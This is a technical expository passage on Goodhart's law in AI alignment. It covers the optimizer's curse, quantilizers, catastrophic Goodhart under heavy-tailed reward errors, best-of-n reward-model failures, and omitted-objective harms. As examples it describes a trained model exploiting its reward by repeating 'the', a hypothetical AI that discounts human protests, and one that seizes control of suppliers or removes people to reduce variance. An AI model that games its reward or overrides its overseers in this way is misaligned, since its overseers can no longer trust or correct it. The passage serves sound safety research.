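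If the prior and the error distribution are right, the curse disappears. Each option's corrected figure is the average of its true value given everything the analyst has seen. Choosing among the options uses only that same information, so on average the winner's true value equals its corrected figure.

In the normal case with equal variances, the correction halves every score. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correction only removes the disappointment. With the ten actions, it also changes the choice. Their true values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, so a normal prior with that mean and standard deviation is a reasonable approximation. A precise estimate of $12 barely changes, because its error variance is tiny compared with the prior's. The best of the imprecise estimates will be about $96 on average, and the correction reduces it to about −$3. An imprecise estimate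 would have to exceed about $770 to rank above the precise one. With the correction, a search that was worse than chance nearly always picks a good action.

*Embedded Agency* gives an even cleaner example. The goal has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals the goal plus or minus 10, with equal odds. Someone who knows how the errors arise can remove nearly all of the noise, even though the proxy looks almost useless. A reading of 11.2, for instance, almost always means a true value of 1.2, since the alternative is 21.2.

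### Yudkowsky's objection to the correction

Yudkowsky doubts anyone will have that knowledge. He coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, and he claims that a powerful search for a high U will tend to end up wherever U exceeds V by the most. One objection to the Bayesian correction, given on Arbital, is that it assumes the prior and the estimates of variance contain no mistakes. If they contain large flaws somewhere, we should expect a search over a very wide space to find them.

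Suppose that, in the equal-variance case, where the correction halves each score, one option in a thousand has an error with a standard deviation of 10, but the analyst has recorded that standard deviation as 1, like all the others. With ten candidates, the chance that any is mislabelled is only 1 percent, and the correction works almost perfectly. With 10,000 candidates, about ten are mislabelled. The best score will be about 5.4 among the correctly labelled options and about 15 among the mislabelled ones, and a mislabelled option will have the highest score roughly 97 percent of the time. The correction halves that option's score to nearly 8, but its expected true value is about 0.15, compared with 2.7 for the best-scoring correctly labelled option.

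So a correction that is right for 99.9 percent of options fails almost completely when the search is wide. The failure in this example is mild because the winner is about as good as an average option. It would be worse if the mislabelled options were bad, as the imprecise actions were in Arbital's example.

*Embedded Agency* adds that the exact Bayesian calculation is very often too hard to carry out, and that it deserves trust only if the prior covers the way the world works. The second problem is worse when the search itself uses the prior. People might reasonably trust a prior to assess proposals that came from elsewhere, but a search that ranks proposals by their corrected value favours those the prior rates too highly. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that human judgement would be reliable under those conditions either.

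An obvious response is to have the system treat its score as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and keep learning. According to Arbital, this removes some errors, but the designers still have to define what is being estimated, and they may define it wrongly. The article describes a hypothetical AI whose target is defined in terms of human brains. At first it knows too little about brains to be sure what the target requires, so it avoids drastic actions and takes people's protests as evidence. Later it learns enough to conclude that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition. Uncertainty then no longer restrains it, and it has no reason to treat the protests as evidence.

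This is a good argument against treating the correction as a guarantee, but it is weaker as a prediction that strong searches will go badly. Arbital itself lists conditions under which a wide search is safe enough: a good prior with known variances, very precise estimates, errors that are mostly shared between options, or a real advantage for the best options that exceeds the uncertainty. The last condition can hold without a perfect prior. In the invented case, if the ten mislabelled options had errors of 1.5 instead of 10, they would seldom score higher than the best of the thousands of correctly labelled options, and the mistake would do little harm.

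Arbital also acknowledges that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. It cites Scott Garrabrant's observation that in the normal case the highest-scoring option is still the best choice and will probably have a very high true value. Its contrasting example uses smiles as a proxy for happiness. A world that maximised happiness would contain more smiles than usual, but a world that maximised smiles would contain far more, and might consist of tiny molecular smiley faces with no happiness in it.

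### Quantilizers

If the errors near the top of the ranking can't be corrected, another option is not to choose the highest-scoring candidate. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to do this in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates her concern with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would accept the crash if it raised profits even slightly.

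A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, a source of options that people already consider acceptable on average, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these options by the stated score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring option the base distribution can produce.

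The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let P(a) be the base probability of option a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No option can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone knows how to measure it. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives:

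expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under P)/q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can cause at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution. This limit has the same form as the earlier one on overestimates among top-scoring options, and the worst case arises when all the harm comes from options in the top tenth. The proof doesn't use the scores, so the limit holds however wrong they are. The designer needs to know only that the base distribution causes little harm on average, not which options are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected any particular apple.

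For the three answers with q = 0.5, the top half contains all of C's 0.02 and 0.48 of A's 0.49. Expected true quality is therefore (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.88, which is higher than best-of-n achieves for any n.

| Method | Chance of C | Expected stated score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Best of 2 | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
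| Best of 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An option can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so its probability can rise by at most a factor of n. Best-of-2 and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 therefore both limit this increase to a factor of two, but the quantilizer gets a higher stated score.

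Taylor proved that this is true in general. *When to use quantilization* (Ryan Carey, 2019) explains that if no option may become more than t times as likely as in the base distribution, raising the top-scoring options to that limit and giving the rest zero probability maximizes the expected score. This is the same as quantilizing with q = 1/t. Carey adds that if intended value is the stated score minus a hidden cost, quantilizing also gives the highest intended value that can be guaranteed in the worst case. But other methods can do better in particular cases. In the table, best-of-10 has a slightly higher true quality than the quantilizer with q = 0.1, although neither can make an option more than ten times as likely.

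When the score is right, a quantilizer does worse than simply taking the highest-scoring candidate. If C had been the best answer, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 would still have returned it only 4 percent of the time. In the normal case with equal variances, where taking the highest score is safe, a random pick from the top 1 percent has an expected true value of about 1.9, while the highest-scoring of a million candidates has 3.4. The quantilizer therefore gives up nearly half of the available gain.

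The loss is largest for excellent options that the base distribution rarely produces. If human planners would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten thousand. The limit on disasters applies to brilliant plans too, and because the proof doesn't depend on what the options are, there is no way to loosen the limit for brilliant plans and keep it for disasters.

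Choosing q is also difficult. For any q between 0.02 and 0.51, the expected true quality in the three-answer example is 0.9 − 0.01/q. It peaks at q = 0.51, is still 0.80 at q = 0.1, and falls to 0.40 at q = 0.02. Below about 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than a single draw. A designer who could see only the stated score would see it improve slightly with each reduction in q and might keep reducing it. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until a failure that may be sudden. It also raises the questions of where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average cost. Without that estimate, the designer can't calculate the limit of 1/q times the average cost.

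Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a system quantilizes each of ten successive steps with q = 0.1. Each step can become up to ten times as likely as before, so a given ten-step sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. If the harm comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless, the bound is useless. Quantilizing over whole ten-step plans would bring the factor back to ten, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans, and useful plans may be very rare in that distribution.

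*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer that improves itself or builds another agent has no particular reason to make the new agent a quantilizer. LessWrong's *Quantilization* accordingly describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. For a single choice from a source with a known average cost c, though, the arithmetic is simple enough to use, since setting q to at least c/r keeps the expected cost at or below a chosen level r.

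## When rare large errors decide the result

With normally distributed errors, a larger search widens the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value, but it still finds a better option. That result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Financial returns, for example, include extreme values much more often than a normal distribution would predict. If a score's errors follow the same pattern, a very large search can end with options that are no better than average.

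### An example with occasional huge errors

Suppose that the true value V follows a standard normal distribution and that the error X is independent of it. X is never below 1, and it exceeds any larger number t with probability 1/t³. On ordinary options this score looks good. The error's standard deviation is 0.87, a little less than V's, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.76. (The average error is 1.5, which has no effect on the ranking.)

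V exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while the error exceeds 6 once in 216. An option with a very high score therefore almost always has an ordinary V and a huge error. The table gives the average V among options that score above a threshold. For comparison, the last column uses a normal error with the same standard deviation and keeps the same share of options.

| Keep options scoring above | Share kept | Average V, error with tail 1/t³ | Average V, normal error |
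|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 3.7 |

Selection works about equally well with either error until it keeps only about the top tenth of options. With the 1/t³ error, selecting more strictly than that makes the result worse, and the top one in a million options are hardly better than options picked at random. They can't be worse than random on average as long as the error is independent of V, because a higher V can then only help an option pass the threshold.

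### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Comparing an option with V = 1 to one with V = 0 shows why. To score above t, the better option needs an error above t − 1, and the other needs an error above t. This table shows how many times more likely the better option is to score above t.

| Error | t = 3 | t = 6 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 290 | 15,000 | about 10⁴³ |
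| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Tail 1/t³ | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.03 |

As the threshold rises, the better option's advantage grows without limit if errors are normal and stays constant if they are exponential. With the 1/t³ tail, the advantage disappears, because an error of at least 99 is very probably at least 100 too, so one extra point of quality makes almost no difference.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The 1/t³ error is heavy-tailed and the normal error is light-tailed. The exponential distribution is also light-tailed, but it is close to the boundary.

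In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for best-of-n when V is bounded and the error is independent of V. As n grows, the winner's expected V approaches the best possible value if errors are normally distributed. If errors have exponential tails, it levels off between the average and the best possible value, and if they are heavy-tailed, it returns to the average.

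### Catastrophic Goodhart

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they often penalize KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward. Their first theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target score, and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some other distribution has a mean above the target and stays within the limit.

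The proof constructs a new distribution over outputs by raising the combined probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t and scaling down the rest. The mean score rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of outputs now score above t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which those outputs became more likely.

Suppose c = 10 and the score has a tail of 1/t³. Raising the share of outputs above t = 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, raising the share from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 requires 0.0003 nats. The mean score rises by about 15 in both cases. With an exponential tail, a rise of about 10 would require roughly 10 nats at either threshold. With a normal tail, it would require about 5,000 nats at t = 1,000.

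In the light-tailed counterpart to this theorem, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, which returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. If V is light-tailed and only the error X is heavy-tailed, both theorems apply, so the stated reward can grow without limit at almost no divergence while V ends up no higher than in the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They extend it to language models, where the model builds its text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Whatever distribution over texts the proof requires, some model can therefore produce it. These results don't assume that V and X are independent.

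The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that if the penalty has a fixed weight, it is more likely that reward and divergence both grow, and V may then grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, a model trained this way can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

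An experiment in the paper produced the effect deliberately in a small language model, Pythia 1B. The stated reward was a reward model's score, which served as the true objective, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. Later, its text consisted largely of that word, and the stated reward passed a billion. According to the paper, clipping the reward would have prevented this.

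#### When the error is light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with a KL penalty, the expected V of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero, provided that V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and the score is continuous.

This is because the best policy reweights outputs by the same exponential factor as in the three-answer example, here exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the exp(X/β) factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the model ends up with the same V as if it had trained on V directly. But this argument requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average for every β. Normal errors meet that condition and exponential errors don't, although the paper's definition counts both as light-tailed. The theorem therefore seems to need a slightly stronger assumption than the one it states.

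#### Conditioning on a high score

Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps every option scoring above t, as in the table at the start of this section. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- *Heavy-tailed error.* The average V of the kept options returns to the overall average as t rises. The error must be "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that a large sum of two errors nearly always comes from one huge error. V's tail must also be thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t.
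- *Light-tailed error.* The average V of the kept options grows without limit. V must have no upper bound, and the probability that the error exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, must go to zero. Normal errors satisfy this and exponential ones do not.

The theorems describe what happens as t goes to infinity, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. In nearly every case, they set V's standard deviation to twice the error's. With normal errors, V rose steadily. With heavy-tailed errors drawn from a log-normal or Student's t-distribution, V usually peaked between a hundred and a thousand candidates and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite variance, selection never helped noticeably.

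*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence prevents the unlimited growth in stated reward that a limit on KL divergence can allow. Rényi divergence is a related measure that more heavily penalizes making rare outputs much more common. The proof covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−xᵃ) for some positive a, which includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/x³. A quantilizer bounds the expected score for any tail because it limits how much likelier any output can become. Its expected score is at most 1/q times the average absolute value of the original scores.

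### Weak, strong and benign forms

Kwa and colleagues ask what happens to V. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang ask whether score and goal remain correlated among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if that correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, making further selection harmful.

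With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, they find a weak form of the problem, in which the goal rises and then stays level while the score keeps growing. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and goal shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. With a power-law error, whose probability of exceeding a value t shrinks like a power of t, the goal rises and then falls sharply to its average without selection.

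The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. The higher the level an error has exceeded, the further above that level it is likely to be. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, so when it does pass, it tends to pass by a wider margin and get a higher score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, one shouldn't select more strictly than the top 49 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule doesn't carry over to other distributions. In the example at the start of this section, the correlation was only 0.76, but keeping the top tenth was close to ideal. When they gave both the goal and the error power-law tails, with the error's much thicker, the harm appeared only when selecting about the top one in four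 million. If the error's tail is thinner than the goal's, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a small model of a recommender system, in which users' preferences drift towards what they have recently seen. The score used to choose the recommender underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, reached only 986 on the goal, while the best available setting reached 56,539. They suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users often produces heavy-tailed errors, but they don't offer this example as proof.

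Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* form and redefine the strong and weak forms, so readers need to check which definitions a later paper uses.

| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | not used | Correlation goes to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation among top scorers is about zero | The goal stays below its maximum |
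| Strong | Correlation among top scorers is negative | The goal falls to its minimum |

A goal that rises and then returns to its average counts as the strong form under the earlier definition but the weak form under the later one. The difference matters because returning to the average is a much milder failure than falling to the minimum.

### Errors that depend on quality

The independence assumption is convenient but often false. A reward model's scores may be much more erratic for bad answers than for good ones, and picking the highest-scoring answer can then be worse than picking at random, as it was with Arbital's ten actions.

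El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected value of the goal can go to minus infinity as selection gets stricter. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is lower. Checking only the error's mean and variance at each level would therefore not reveal the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that goal and error are independent in two worked cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal above a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that a is greater than b, which makes the slope in m positive, so the expected goal rises with the threshold. Without that assumption the slope can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and selection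 lowers the expected goal from the start.

In the second case, the goal is never negative and the error is heavy-tailed, with large errors concentrated where the goal is close to zero. Selection drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The thickness of the error's tail is therefore not enough to predict how much damage selection does, or even whether a heavier tail makes the damage worse.

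Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from the first case that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. That holds for jointly normal variables with the variances they assume, but not in general. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the score is exact, except that options with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4. These noisy options eventually take over the top of the ranking, so V can't grow without limit. (The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0. It should be 1, since a normal error still favours the best of the noisy options.)

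Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded quality V. If the error is normal but its spread varies with quality, strong selection leads to the quality level with the widest spread. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than a random pick once n is large enough, even though the error has no heavy tail.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out where the decline begins for problems with right and wrong answers. The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about:

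n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the formula gives about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹, which is more than anyone will ever draw. Accuracy falls to zero in the limit in both cases, but this matters in practice only in the first.

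### Bounded scores and moderate pressure

A model that reads texts of limited length can give only finitely many different scores, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them over the range they cover.

Bounding the score keeps it from growing without limit but doesn't make selection safe. In the three-answer example, all the scores lay between 0 and 1, and the worst answer still won. Clipping the score to a narrower range can also create a new gap between the stated and intended objectives. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

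The theorems also do not establish how much selection it takes to get near the limit. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality clearly declined within 512 candidates when errors came from Student's t-distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, even though the distribution is also heavy-tailed and quality must eventually return to the average.

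They also prove that if two scores are equally informative about quality except in the top fraction δ of their rankings, the results of best-of-n under the two scores differ by at most nδ times the range of V. A defect confined to the top ten-thousandth of the ranking can therefore change the result of best-of-32 by at most 0.32 percent of that range, although it could ruin best-of-100,000.

### Measurements of reward models

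Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail.

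Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for inputs that Starling would score highly. The best input they found scored only about two points above ordinary text and had a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that produced it 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. The search therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, which requires huge rewards from text that is only moderately unlikely. However, it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

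These tests examine the score U, but the theorems are about the error X. A light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely, but it doesn't show whether the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it does, because other researchers have seen true quality fall under optimisation, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

More recent measurements support that suspicion. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had higher variance. In some settings, best-of-n became less accurate as n grew.

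Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One was a Starling 7B model, apparently the same one that had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. On code, choosing its highest-scoring answer out of 32 instead of a random answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. The spread of the top scores predicted such failures poorly. Comparing those scores with known correct answers predicted them very well, but so did an ordinary measure of how often the model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

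### Whether a general limit on optimisation follows

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from this mathematics. They argue that developers can never fully specify what they want from a general-purpose AI system and that training never fully achieves what they do specify, so some gap always remains. Its tail can't be known because nobody can write down the true goal. They claim that avoiding strong Goodhart "requires" the gap to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default, that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and that developers must accept a limit on how far they optimise.

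The claim about thinner tails is mistaken, because a thinner error tail is sufficient in some of the independent cases but not necessary. In the earlier example of independent normal errors with nine times the goal's variance, the error's tail is much thicker than the goal's, but V still rises without limit. When V is bounded, it has no tail at all, and best-of-n with independent normal errors still approaches the best possible value. When the error depends on quality, as it probably does in the systems that concern Maier and colleagues, comparing the two tails isn't enough to determine the outcome.

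An unknown tail also doesn't make the worst case likely. In every example where the goal falls to its minimum or to minus infinity, error and quality depend on each other in a particular way. Such dependence may well be common, but that has to be measured. Measurements on reward models so far show harm in some settings and improvement in most.

Their claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is partly right. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. For the second case, the paper defines a "hacking threshold" beyond which further selection lowers true reward, and offers methods that developers can tune to stay near it. Gui and colleagues estimated a maximum number of candidates from one half of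 their data and found that this limit improved results on the other half in the code tasks at risk. Yano and colleagues estimate the stopping point from the scores alone.

These methods work where someone can check answers, at least during development, and none can certify a search much larger than the one tested. Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can locate the breaking point for a goal that nobody can check. But this also undermines their remedy, because nobody can then tell whether a proposed limit lies below that point. The mathematics supports the narrower warning that success under light selection is weak evidence of success under much heavier selection. Their further claim that a failing objective leads to a loss of human control depends on assumptions about what trained systems pursue, which no theorem about tails can establish.

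## Objectives that leave something out

A score is often wrong because it omits something people care about, so its error need not be random. The user of the Outcome Pump, for example, asked for distance between his mother and a burning building but left out her survival.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if an objective mentions only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice.

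A search changes a variable left out of the score when that variable shares a resource such as money, time, land or attention with the variables in the score. Moving a little of the resource from the omitted variable to a scored one raises the score, so the search selects that option and repeats the trade until nothing is left to take. If the omitted variable shares nothing with the scored ones, its value depends on other causes.

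Suppose a budget of 12 pays for three goods. The intended objective V is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so every good adds value, but each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The stated objective U is the same sum without the third good.

| Amounts of the three goods | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
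| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 4.86 | 5.31 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At the start, moving a small amount of money from the third good to the first adds 0.5 to V per unit and subtracts only 0.16. At (4, 4, 4) the gain and the loss are equal, and V is as high as the budget allows. Further moves still raise U but lower V. The last step in the table adds 0.04 to U and subtracts 0.41 from V. This is a simple case of extremal Goodhart, since U and V rise together at first, and then V falls while U keeps rising.

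The score does harm because it underrates (4, 4, 4) by 2 but rates (6, 6, 0) correctly, even though it overrates none of these allocations.

In this example, V also falls below its starting value only after more than 99 percent of the budget has gone to the first two goods. If V were just the total amount of the three goods, every way of spending the budget would give V a value of 12, and the omission would do no harm.

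Russell's claim is also less obvious when a system only has to reach an ordinary value. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that makes widgets. Efficient production yields 15, while taking over the world's widget industry yields 10,000. An AI that maximises output has a reason to take over the industry, but one with a target of 15 could apparently just do its job. The post then points out a difficulty. If the score is minus the squared distance from 15, its expected value is:

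expected score = −(variance of output) − (average output − 15)²

An AI that already averages 15 widgets can still raise its score by making output more predictable, perhaps by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. The objective therefore still favours an extreme, now the lowest possible variance. This incentive shrinks quickly as the variance falls. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 widgets to 0.1 raises the expected score from −4 to −0.01, and perfect control could add only another 0.01. Even a small penalty on effort would outweigh that last gain, but a strict maximiser with no such penalty would keep reducing the variance.

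### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission of this kind must eventually do harm, and when the harm is unlimited. (They write U for what the human wants, which is V here.) Their model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world is a list of attributes, and V strictly increases with every one of them.
- A constraint, which also tightens strictly as any attribute rises, limits which combinations are possible. Each attribute has a lower bound.
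- U depends on only some of the attributes and strictly increases with each of those.
- A robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes U to its maximum, or upwards without limit if it has none.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. Otherwise, the robot could still increase U by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the room this frees under the constraint to raise a mentioned one. This is why the third good ends at zero. The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, because V may have risen on the way.

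The second theorem concerns how far V can fall. If the set of feasible states with V at or above a given level is bounded for every level, then optimising any incomplete score eventually brings V down to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds from any starting state. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some level, a robot can push some incomplete score to its limit while V keeps returning to that level or higher.

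The bounded set means roughly that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace this to diminishing returns or rising resource use. Suppose that V = A + B, that U = A, and that holding an attribute at level s uses s + eˢ units of a shared resource. Raising A from 5 to 6 takes about 256 units. Once B is well below zero, each point of B that the robot gives up frees only about one unit, so raising A by that one point lowers V by about 255. Raising A from 6 to 7 takes about 694 units. If each attribute used only s units, each point added to A would take one point from B, and V would stay the same however far the robot went.

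"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a content recommender. The true value, V, is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the score because these are easier to measure. As the recommender optimizes the score, V rises at first, then levels off and drops below its starting value. The same happens when the score is built from any other pair of attributes.

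But the loss in this example is limited. If U is the sum of the two chosen attributes, the robot ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, which gives a V of about 14.1, compared with a best possible V of 20. V can't fall further because pushing diversity below zero would use up room under the constraint instead of freeing it. The second theorem assumes that the constraint function increases with each attribute, but a sum of squares doesn't increase with an attribute that is below zero. The recommender therefore doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, although the paper presents it as meeting them.

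Ordinary tasks break the other assumptions too. Many omitted things can't fall very far, like the third good, which stopped at zero. Many don't compete with the task at all. A program that schedules a hospital's operating theatres can use up the staff's rest, but it can't use up the town's drinking water. Real searches also stop before they are complete, and in the three-goods example any search that stopped just short of the end would have left the owner better off than at the start. Finally, more is not always better, as with room temperature or the dose of a drug.

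*Consequences of Misaligned AI* was published in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. On the paper's NeurIPS review page, an anonymous reviewer complained that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. In the reviewer's paraphrase, the second theorem is that going arbitrarily far must do unlimited harm unless one can go arbitrarily far without doing unlimited harm. That is a little unfair, since the theorem also identifies what makes it possible to go that far, namely an omitted attribute with a very low floor that the robot can keep trading away. But it doesn't show how often real tasks have such an attribute.

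### Limiting impact and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any omitted attribute. If U is V with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in U is an equal gain in V.

This prevents harm but can also prevent improvement. With the third good fixed at 10, only 2 units of budget remain for the others, and (1, 1) is already the best way to divide them, so V stays at 5.16 when it could have reached 6. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the world changes by itself. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the score, a robot told to keep omitted attributes constant would have to keep cutting the tree.

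The second remedy is to let a person observe the state at regular intervals and then give the robot a new score or switch it off. This can't work against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute to gain a tiny amount of a mentioned one. The only safe response is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as far as necessary to raise the mentioned ones.

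The person must then choose the right attributes. An attribute's *sensitivity* is how much V gains when the attribute takes up one more unit of the constraint. If the score covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any increase in U also increases V, as long as the state stays close to where it was. In the three-goods example, the sensitivities start at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16, so leaving out the third good is correct. They all reach 0.25 at (4, 4, 4), where the person should switch the robot off. The guarantee requires the robot to change the state only slightly between checks. A fast robot could reach (6, 6, 0) before the next check.

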